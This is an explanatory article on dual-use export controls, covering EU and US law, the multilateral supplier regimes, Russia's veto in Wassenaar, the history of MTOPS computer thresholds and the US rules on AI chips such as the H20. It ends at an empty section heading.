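# Export controls on dual-use technology and the monitoring of procurement networks

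## What dual-use export controls are and who applies them

Dual-use export controls are laws under which a government decides whether certain civilian goods, software and technology may leave the country. Dual-use items have both civilian and military or weapons uses, and can include precision lathes, corrosion-resistant pumps and AI chips. A company may need a licence from its government to sell such an item abroad, and the government can refuse. Refused buyers often try again through intermediaries, so much of enforcement concerns procurement networks, meaning the buyers, front companies, brokers, shippers and paymasters who obtain controlled items for a hidden customer.

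Most dual-use trade goes ahead. According to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026), EU member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. They refused 487 transactions. China was the largest destination by value, at 25%, followed by the United States at 21%.

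Export controls differ in principle from sanctions. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, whereas trade sanctions single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. In practice states have blurred this distinction, and the American controls on chips for China fall somewhere between the two.

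### From order to delivery

Suppose a German firm receives an order for a five-axis milling machine from a company in Malaysia that makes pump housings. The firm first has to find out whether the machine is on the control list, a published list of items defined by technical parameters. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB, explains that the EU's list has ten categories and that every item on it needs a licence to leave the Union. Machine tools come under Category 2, materials processing. The main entry for them, 2B001, sets a threshold for precision, measured by how closely an axis returns to the same position when the machine repeats a movement. A machine more precise than the threshold needs a licence, but a cheaper, less precise model may not.

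If the machine is on the list, the firm applies to the German licensing office, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) leaves each licensing decision to national authorities. The application names the end user, who will finally hold the machine, and the end use, which is what the machine is for. Officials care more about these two facts than about the name on the invoice, because the buyer named there may not be the end user. Cadence Design Systems, a US maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. According to the US authorities, Cadence had reason to know that this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, to which it could not sell without a special licence. Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's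 *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

If the milling machine falls just short of the limit in 2B001, the firm may still need a licence under a catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when the exporter knows or is told of a prohibited use or user. In EU law the prohibited uses include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. Some member states set a lower threshold. Luxembourg and Hungary, in provisions printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), require a licence if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting" such a use. Suspicion is easier to prove than knowledge, which matters when a firm avoids asking about an unusual order.

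Under the European Union's regulation, a firm that ships a machine abroad is also exporting when its engineers email the customer the software that runs it or describe controlled technology over the telephone. A licence for the machine does not automatically cover every later discussion of how to improve its performance.

After delivery, the pump maker may sell the machine on. A sale to another country is a re-export, and a sale within the same country is what US rules call an in-country transfer. Either may need permission. Diversion is the movement of an item to an end user or country that the seller's licence or the law does not allow. It can happen during transshipment through a third country, or years after an honest buyer took delivery. Officials worry most about cases in which the declared end user never meant to keep the goods. Some governments now treat whole countries as diversion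 risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule on AI chips, requires a licence for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

### Why states control more than weapons

A state that tries to build a missile in secret usually does so because nobody will sell it one. It can often do the final assembly at home, but it may be unable to make, or to make quickly and well, the bearings, gyroscopes, heat-resistant composites and precision metal-cutting machines it needs. Civilian industry makes and uses all of these, so a law that covered only finished weapons would not restrict their export. Such a law would also leave out chemicals with both civilian and military uses, such as a solvent used in ballpoint-pen ink that is also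 a precursor of mustard gas.

This reasoning holds only if the item is hard to make and the firms able to make it are in countries willing to refuse to export it. Otherwise, the programme will make the item itself or buy it elsewhere.

The first condition changes with time, so items need to be removed from the lists as well as added. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep a common list. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems because these no longer had military significance. At the same meeting, they revised the entries for lasers, including types common in car factories and shipyards. An entry that stays on the list too long burdens civilian buyers without improving security. According to SIPRI, India and Mexico were at first sceptical of the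 controls because they thought these were keeping advanced technology from them, but both later joined in.

### The supplier regimes and Resolution 1540

The second condition is harder, since no government can meet it alone. If Germany blocks the sale of the milling machine and Switzerland sells a similar one, the German firm loses an order and the buyer is delayed by perhaps a few weeks. Exporting states have tried to prevent this since the start of the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and later from China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to one of those countries needed the consent of all the others. CoCom closed in 1994.

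Four supplier regimes now share the work of coordinating export controls. Each is a group of exporting states that agree on common control lists, which each state applies through its own law. The membership figures below are SIPRI's for the end of 2023.

| Regime | Founded | Subject | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974–75 | Nuclear materials and equipment, and related dual-use items | 48 |
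| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 43, including the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 |

Two of the multilateral export control regimes were created in response to the misuse of civilian exports. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters began meeting soon afterwards as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group was formed after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, having bought ingredients and equipment for them from ordinary chemical companies.

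The Wassenaar Arrangement has a different origin, as the replacement for CoCom. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and reached agreement in December 1995. Russia, until recently the main target of the controls, became a founding member of the group that writes them. Members can no longer veto individual sales, and each decides its own licence applications.

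None of the four regimes is a treaty. Their members make all decisions by consensus, and an earlier SIPRI survey describes the resulting guidelines and lists as politically rather than legally binding. A list entry has no legal force until a state writes it into its own law. In the British control list, the UK government (2025) prints a letter under each entry that comes from an international agreement: W for Wassenaar, M for the missile regime, A for the Australia Group, and N or T for the two nuclear lists.

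UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every state, whether or not it belongs to one of the regimes, to establish and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including controls on related materials, equipment and technology. Unlike the regimes, it has no control list. Governments that want to comply must find one elsewhere, and the obvious choice is the regimes' lists, which anyone may copy. György Molnár, who heads the Wassenaar secretariat, called Wassenaar's lists "a public good" in a speech to an arms-trade conference, and said that the secretariat's outreach extends to 45 countries outside the group (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). The resolution also does not cover conventional arms, so only national law, with or without Wassenaar behind it, can stop the export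 of a milling machine to a tank factory.

### National law

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern dual-use exports. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List of items and the Entity List of foreign parties. Exports to parties on the Entity List need a special licence, which BIS usually refuses. Miller & Chevalier counted 143 names added to the Entity List in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

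The American system stands out because it applies to American goods after they leave the country and to some goods that were never there. In one recent case, the equipment maker Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of partly American machines to South Korea after a customer went on the Entity List. Its compliance staff used a test from import law to conclude that the work in Korea had made the machines Korean products. BIS treated the machines as American and the sales as unlicensed re-exports, and the company agreed to pay about $252 million. In another recent case, two of Bosch's German subsidiaries supplied Huawei with sensors and car software produced using equipment and components derived from US technology. Those products needed an American licence under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Bosch's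 penalty was about $36 million.

Goods move freely among the EU's 27 countries, so an item missing from one country's control list could leave the Union through that country. The EU's regulation therefore sets a common list. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven amendments between September 2021 and December 2025. Six updated the list of items, and one removed Russia as a destination for the EU's general authorisations, which are standing permissions that spare exporters an individual application. Member states may also keep national lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) describes a provision that lets one state require a licence for an item that appears only on another state's list. A control can therefore spread from country to country without a common decision.

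China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. The Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use exports under it, and the law expressly allows countermeasures against a country that harms China by abusing export controls. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied to join the other three regimes in the 2000s, but their members had doubts about its record on proliferation, and China's own interest faded. Since 2023, as SIPRI recounts, it has extended its controls to critical minerals and the technology for processing them. It has used them in response to American chip controls and tariffs, and against Japan after its prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. China describes these measures as protecting national security and meeting non-proliferation duties. They go far beyond the regimes' lists, though much the same is true of American chip controls. In October 2026 the ministry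 moved to add 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

### The deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Wassenaar works by consensus, so each of its 42 members has a veto. Russia has used its veto to block new entries on the control list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes the small number of changes that the regimes agreed in 2024 to "the behaviour of Russia". Quantum computers were among the blocked entries. The December 2024 meeting updated entries on intrusion software and network surveillance but reached no agreement on quantum computing, according to Timewell, a Japanese company that writes on trade compliance. Russia has also held up the admission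 of new members "for some time", according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

Expelling Russia would run into the same rule. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, Russia would not vote for its own removal and does not want to leave, since membership gives it status and a veto over proposals that might harm it. Russia still allows routine maintenance, such as the 2025 changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, but it has blocked several major additions covering the technologies that the other members most want to control.

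To get around the block, the other states agree on the technical wording among themselves, often in discussions at Wassenaar, and then each adopts the blocked entry in national law. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, reports that a growing number of states did this in 2025, along with the EU.

The EU needed some legal ingenuity to do this. The Commission may amend the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or under treaties, and a vetoed proposal creates no commitment. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", further commitments to control additional items. The Commission took this to be enough, even though Wassenaar had not listed the items. The new entries appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November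 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* treats the change as a shift in policy. In the EU's system the last three digits of an entry show where it came from, with numbers below 100 for Wassenaar (the milling machine's 2B001, for instance), the 100s for the missile regime and the 200s for the nuclear group. The items that Wassenaar had not agreed went into the 500s.

That series is growing. In September 2026 the Commission announced further additions, including some advanced computing chips and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). They took effect on 20 November. Britain is making a similar change. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) combines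 the regimes' agreed changes from 2025 with extra controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to come into force on 1 December, according to an update reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The veto's effect now depends on the item. It probably matters little for advanced chipmaking equipment, because only a handful of countries make the machines and most of them are in the group that acts together. It matters more for items that many countries can make, because states outside the regimes copy the Wassenaar list and may never adopt an entry that exists only in European or British law. Coordination among like-minded states also needs the United States, which has become less interested. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel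 to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments, and SIPRI notes that the United States has since used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. Wassenaar will hold its thirtieth-anniversary plenary in Vienna in December 2026, with a South Korean chair and Russia still a member.

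## Choosing which items to control and where to set the limit

To write a control list entry, governments decide which item is worth controlling, and then how good a version of it must be before a sale needs a licence. Both decisions mainly affect honest buyers, who outnumber weapons programmes in the market for almost any dual-use item.

### What makes an item worth controlling

In the 1990s the US Commerce and Defense departments sponsored research on when controls on powerful computers make sense. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) gave three conditions in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. First, there must be problems of great importance to national security that nobody can solve well without such computers. Second, countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. Third, the computers must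 have features that make effective control possible. The same conditions apply to other items, such as steel alloys and vacuum pumps.

How much an item matters depends on the programme. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, point out that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. Denying a country fast computers will therefore not stop it from building a basic bomb, though it may slow an established nuclear power that wants more sophisticated weapons.

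Control is easier when few countries make the item. In 1984 the United States and Japan were the two main makers of supercomputers, so an agreement between their governments could cover most of the market. If a capable supplier stays outside the agreement, the item has what US rules call foreign availability. Officials test for this by asking whether buyers can get items of comparable quality from non-American sources in quantities that would make the American control ineffective. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes this assessment as the main way to determine foreign availability under US rules.

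An exporter must also be able to tell the sensitive version of an item from the ordinary one, preferably from a data sheet. Otherwise the control either covers both versions or depends on guesswork.

Finally, controls reduce trade. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* quotes a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the whole American system cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year. For computers, the sums at stake later looked much smaller. In fiscal 2004 US firms applied for licences to send China $35 million of computer equipment, software and technology, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, while US exports of computers and components to China came to $780 million in 2004. The licence figure probably understates the cost, since it leaves out customers who bought elsewhere to avoid the wait.

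### Frequency changers on the nuclear list

A frequency changer sets the speed of an electric motor by converting mains electricity, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, to another frequency. Factories use frequency changers to run fans, pumps and conveyor belts, and enrichment plants use them to run gas centrifuges, which have to spin very fast and very steadily.

Entry 3.A.1 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers frequency changers that can drive a motor if they deliver at least 40 volt-amperes in more than one phase, operate at 600 hertz or more, and hold their frequency to better than 0.2%. Those made specially for centrifuges come under a separate nuclear list, so this entry concerns general-purpose equipment.

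Of the three conditions, the one on frequency excludes the most equipment. Nearly any industrial drive meets the power condition, since 40 volt-amperes is about what an old-fashioned light bulb draws. But an ordinary fan or pump motor runs near mains frequency, about a tenth of the 600-hertz limit, and most civilian customers have no use for frequencies that high. Some do, including makers of high-speed machine tools, and the entry makes an allowance for them. A frequency changer built into a particular machine is controlled only if it would meet all three conditions when removed, it is the principal element of what the customer is buying, and removing it is feasible.

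A drive that stops at 590 hertz falls outside the entry, although it may differ very little from one that reaches 600. The two may even use the same hardware, with software limiting the frequency of one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore also lists software specially designed to unlock the extra performance, and leaves national authorities to decide whether a particular drive meets the conditions, given both its hardware and its software. The guidelines also call for a catch-all control on unlisted items that are or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity, so an exporter selling a drive that stops below 600 hertz still has to consider who is buying it and why.

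The entry for maraging steel, a very strong alloy, covers steel "capable of" a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals, before or after heat treatment. It therefore includes softer steel that would reach that strength once heat-treated. Pieces measuring 75 millimetres or less in every direction are exempt.

Limits like these can stand for years because they follow from what a centrifuge physically requires. Computers gave officials no such fixed point.

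### The MTOPS limits

In the 1990s, US rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Manufacturers calculated this figure from a machine's design. It was a theoretical maximum, and actual performance varied with the task.

The limits rose nearly a thousandfold in about a decade. The table shows the level above which an export needed a licence, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson and to GAO. From 1996 the figures are for "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and the dates are those of the announcements or rules.

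| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. It examined whether the premises behind computer controls still held and where a limit could be set. A workable limit has to be above the performance of machines too common for governments to control, and below the performance that important military work requires. Goodman and his colleagues put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected 7,000 to be available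 worldwide by 1997. Many American national security applications ran at about 7,000, or at 10,000 and above, so the range for a workable limit was narrow and shrinking.

The Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan and other close partners, needed no licence. Tier 2, which took in much of Latin America, Asia and Africa, had a limit of 10,000. Tier 3 had the split limit in the table, and the government virtually prohibited sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

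GAO doubted that foreign competition justified the change. Its September 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*, reported that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the overseas market and had to obey American controls. US manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3, and Russia, China and India had built only limited machines of their own. The Stanford study's principal author and Defense officials also told GAO that nobody had assessed in 1995 what military advantage particular countries would gain from the exports.

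### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

The split limit required exporters to know who was buying. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a GAO report, explains that after 1996 companies had to determine for themselves whether a customer was military or connected with weapons proliferation, and so whether to apply for a licence.

IBM began negotiating with Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, in early 1995. In February 1996 it sought permission to sell the laboratory a model of its RS/6000 computer, and the Commerce Department refused in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998). IBM's Moscow subsidiary nonetheless sold the laboratory 17 computers that year without a licence. Citing court papers, Miller (1998) reported in the Washington Post that the subsidiary told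 headquarters the machines were for oil field research, but that an IBM employee installed at least 16 of them at Arzamas-16.

The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998. Russia refused to return the computers and said it did not know where the seventeenth was. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move the machines from the weapons facility to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov, which opened in October 1999.

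In September 1996 another American company, Silicon Graphics, sent four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's other main warhead design laboratory, according to the Arms Control Association. The company said it had not applied for a licence because it did not know the site was nuclear. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* notes that a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges.

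A more precise measure of computer speed would not have prevented either sale. Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required the president to justify each change in the limits with a report on foreign availability, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect US security.

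### Why the limits kept failing

Ordinary chips kept catching up with the limit. When the government set it at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 by early 2001, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). Officials had set the limit just above that computer's rating. By 2004 new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the faster ones would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

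The limits rose because officials could no longer control computers at the lower performance levels, not because the military tasks had become less sensitive. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power of a mass-produced Pentium chip a few years later. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

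The other difficulty was clustering, which means linking many small computers to work on one problem. By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of 2000 would have reached that figure if their ratings are simply added, and none of them needed a licence. GAO printed photographs of clusters at Clemson University in the United States and at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

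Officials at Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running it, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. The State Department disagreed and argued that clustering had made control impossible.

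In 2000 GAO called export controls on computers ineffective because buyers could cluster small machines. In 2002 it criticised the White House for allowing unrestricted sales of large machines that some countries had trouble building themselves. These positions are compatible if clusters suited only some military work. That is plausible, because clusters work well for problems that split into independent pieces but poorly when the pieces must constantly exchange data.

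GAO's criticism of the official justifications is harder to answer. President Clinton's report of August 2000 covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit. President George W. Bush's report of December 2001 predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early in 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys, an American company, was making one. No foreign supplier on the list offered the machine whose availability was supposed to justify the increase. Commerce officials said they had not done a foreign availability assessment because industry had made its case informally. The other members of Wassenaar still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS.

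### The replacement of MTOPS

By then hardly anyone defended MTOPS as a measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997 a Defense Department working group had found that the ratings of delivered systems could be off by a factor of two.

Specialists proposed several replacements for MTOPS. Counting processors would have been simpler, but a technical committee advising the Commerce Department found it no more accurate than MTOPS, and the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Testing computers on a standard problem would have measured something closer to real work, but industry representatives warned that designers could defeat the purpose of any particular test. Others suggested controlling the equipment that links computers into clusters, but buyers could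 get most of that equipment from other countries.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), separate from the main panel's findings, had already described fixed supercomputer limits as obsolete and proposed indexing them to the market instead. One version, from Sandia National Laboratories, would have set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced chip, with sales reviewed every six months. This would have kept the limit up to date but, as one US official told GAO, it would have had no basis in national security.

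In December 2005 the members of Wassenaar agreed on a new formula, adjusted peak performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in April 2006 through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula measures how many additions and multiplications a computer can perform each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. The result is given in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second adjusted for the type of processor. BIS removed the last references to MTOPS from its regulations in November 2007 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007).

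The new formula still measured theoretical speed against a fixed limit, and critics had said beforehand that replacing one measure of speed with another would not solve the underlying problem. GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (June 2006) that the official case for the new limit again did not fully meet the requirements of the fiscal year 1998 law. By 2016 Wassenaar had agreed to raise the limit, and the United States followed.

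### Fixed limits and case-by-case judgement

Supporters of MTOPS had a reasonable argument for keeping an imperfect measure. A published limit is the same for every exporter, can be raised as technology advances, and lets companies plan products and sales without asking an official. It also gives governments something definite to agree on, which matters in a group like Wassenaar, where each member runs its own licensing. But manufacturers can design products to fall just under a published limit, as later happened with AI chips and American limits.

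Case-by-case judgement suits the way military usefulness varies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the national security agencies found in the late 1990s that "there is no definitive line" between levels of computing power that are militarily useful and those that are not. The same computer could be harmless at a bank and dangerous in a weapons laboratory. But individual review is slow and requires knowledge that governments may lack. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked the US national security community which countries could put powerful computers to which military uses, and received few answers.

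The choice between the two methods depends partly on volume. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15. Officials can examine 16 applications closely, but they could not have done the same for processors that companies expected to produce in the tens of thousands each month. A high limit can therefore make careful judgement possible by reducing the number of cases, provided that the items below it matter less.

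In January 2003 the United States relaxed controls on general-purpose microprocessors and relied more on judging the buyer. Civilian buyers in China and Russia could now get chips above the old limit of 6,500 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers there still needed one, so exporters had to know whether a customer was civilian or military.

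## The rules on AI chips, from October 2022 to November 2026

The United States relaxed its controls on microprocessors in 2003, when fast processors were everyday goods with many makers. AI chips, which multiply large tables of numbers far faster than ordinary processors can, have few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, so controls on AI chips have a better chance of working. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines for making them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*.

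### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. TPP excludes the speedup from skipping zeros, which doubles many of the speeds Nvidia advertises.

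Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, so the TPP is the same. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, about 15% of the H100's.

Like MTOPS, TPP is a theoretical maximum and ignores how quickly data reaches the processor.

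If the rules limited only TPP, a buyer could link many small chips that each fall just under the limit. The rules therefore also use performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 and H20 both have 814 square millimetres of silicon, with densities of 19.4 and 2.9 respectively.

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the US control list, as revised by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For chips meant for data centres, they are:

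| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporting a chip under 3A090.a to China requires a licence. *All In*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes chips under 3A090.b as being in "a grey zone", where the exporter must notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before a sale. Rhodium also notes that the rules separate data-centre chips from consumer chips, which may qualify for an exemption.

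Together these limits leave little room for a fast data-centre chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 1.6, but chipmaking machines can print a single piece of only about 850 square millimetres. A chip made from one piece of silicon therefore has to stay below 2,400 to avoid the entry altogether. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under that limit.

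### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design a chip that stayed within the limits. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that, under the 2022 version of the entry, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both 4,800 in processing performance and 600 gigabytes a second in its links to other chips. Officials reasoned that training a large AI model takes many fast chips working together, so a chip with slow links would be much less useful for it.

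Nvidia's A100 barely reached both limits. The company reduced the chip's link speed, kept its processing power the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the newer H100 to make the H800. The table gives Nvidia's published link speeds, with TPP and density calculated from its published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density |
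|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

BIS later concluded that, despite their slower links, the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). In October 2023 BIS dropped the link threshold and added one for performance density, which put both chips back under control. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, says in *The H20 Problem* that the H800 had by then been on the market for nearly seven months.

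Nvidia then designed the H20. It has far less processing power than the H800, but its links run at the H100's full speed and its memory is faster than the H100's, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters most when a finished model answers questions, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running models, a difference that TPP does not capture.

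In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. It cited the chip's memory and link speeds but left the published limits unchanged. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from the sales. Critics of fixed limits could see the H20 as proof that companies will always design chips to fall just within them. But deciding outside the published rules makes it harder for companies to plan, and Nvidia could not plan for either the letter or its reversal three months later.

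### Chips and machines made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and the servers that contain them may never pass through the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule. For the rule to apply, a chip must meet the limits in 3A090. It must also have been produced using specified American technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software, so advanced chips nearly always meet this second condition. A British company that designed an equivalent of the H100 and had it made in Taiwan would need an American licence to sell it to China.

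China could avoid the chip controls by making its own chips. In 2014 its government set a goal of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The October 2022 rules therefore also required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and restricted the help that American engineers could give those factories.

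Some of the machines come from Dutch and Japanese companies. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and it also leads in the older generation of lithography. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies make equipment for coating, etching and cleaning. If these companies had kept selling to China, its factories could have replaced some American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones.

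Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls after talks with Washington. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's older-generation machines that September. ASML already could not get Dutch licences to send its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Neither country's measure names China as its target.

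In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended US export controls to more foreign-made equipment. The same package introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and added 140 parties to the Entity List. It exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes as a reward. The exemption also put pressure on other countries to adopt such controls, because their companies' exports were otherwise subject to American licensing.

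Controls on equipment cannot stop a Chinese company from ordering chips from a foreign factory under another name. The US government learned that Huawei, the Chinese technology group, had obtained more than two million pieces of advanced silicon through shell companies, as the Institute for Progress recounts. TSMC had made them. In January 2025 BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which reverses the burden of proof. The factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. It could do so if the designer was on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The H100 has 80 billion.)

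### From worldwide licensing to sales in China

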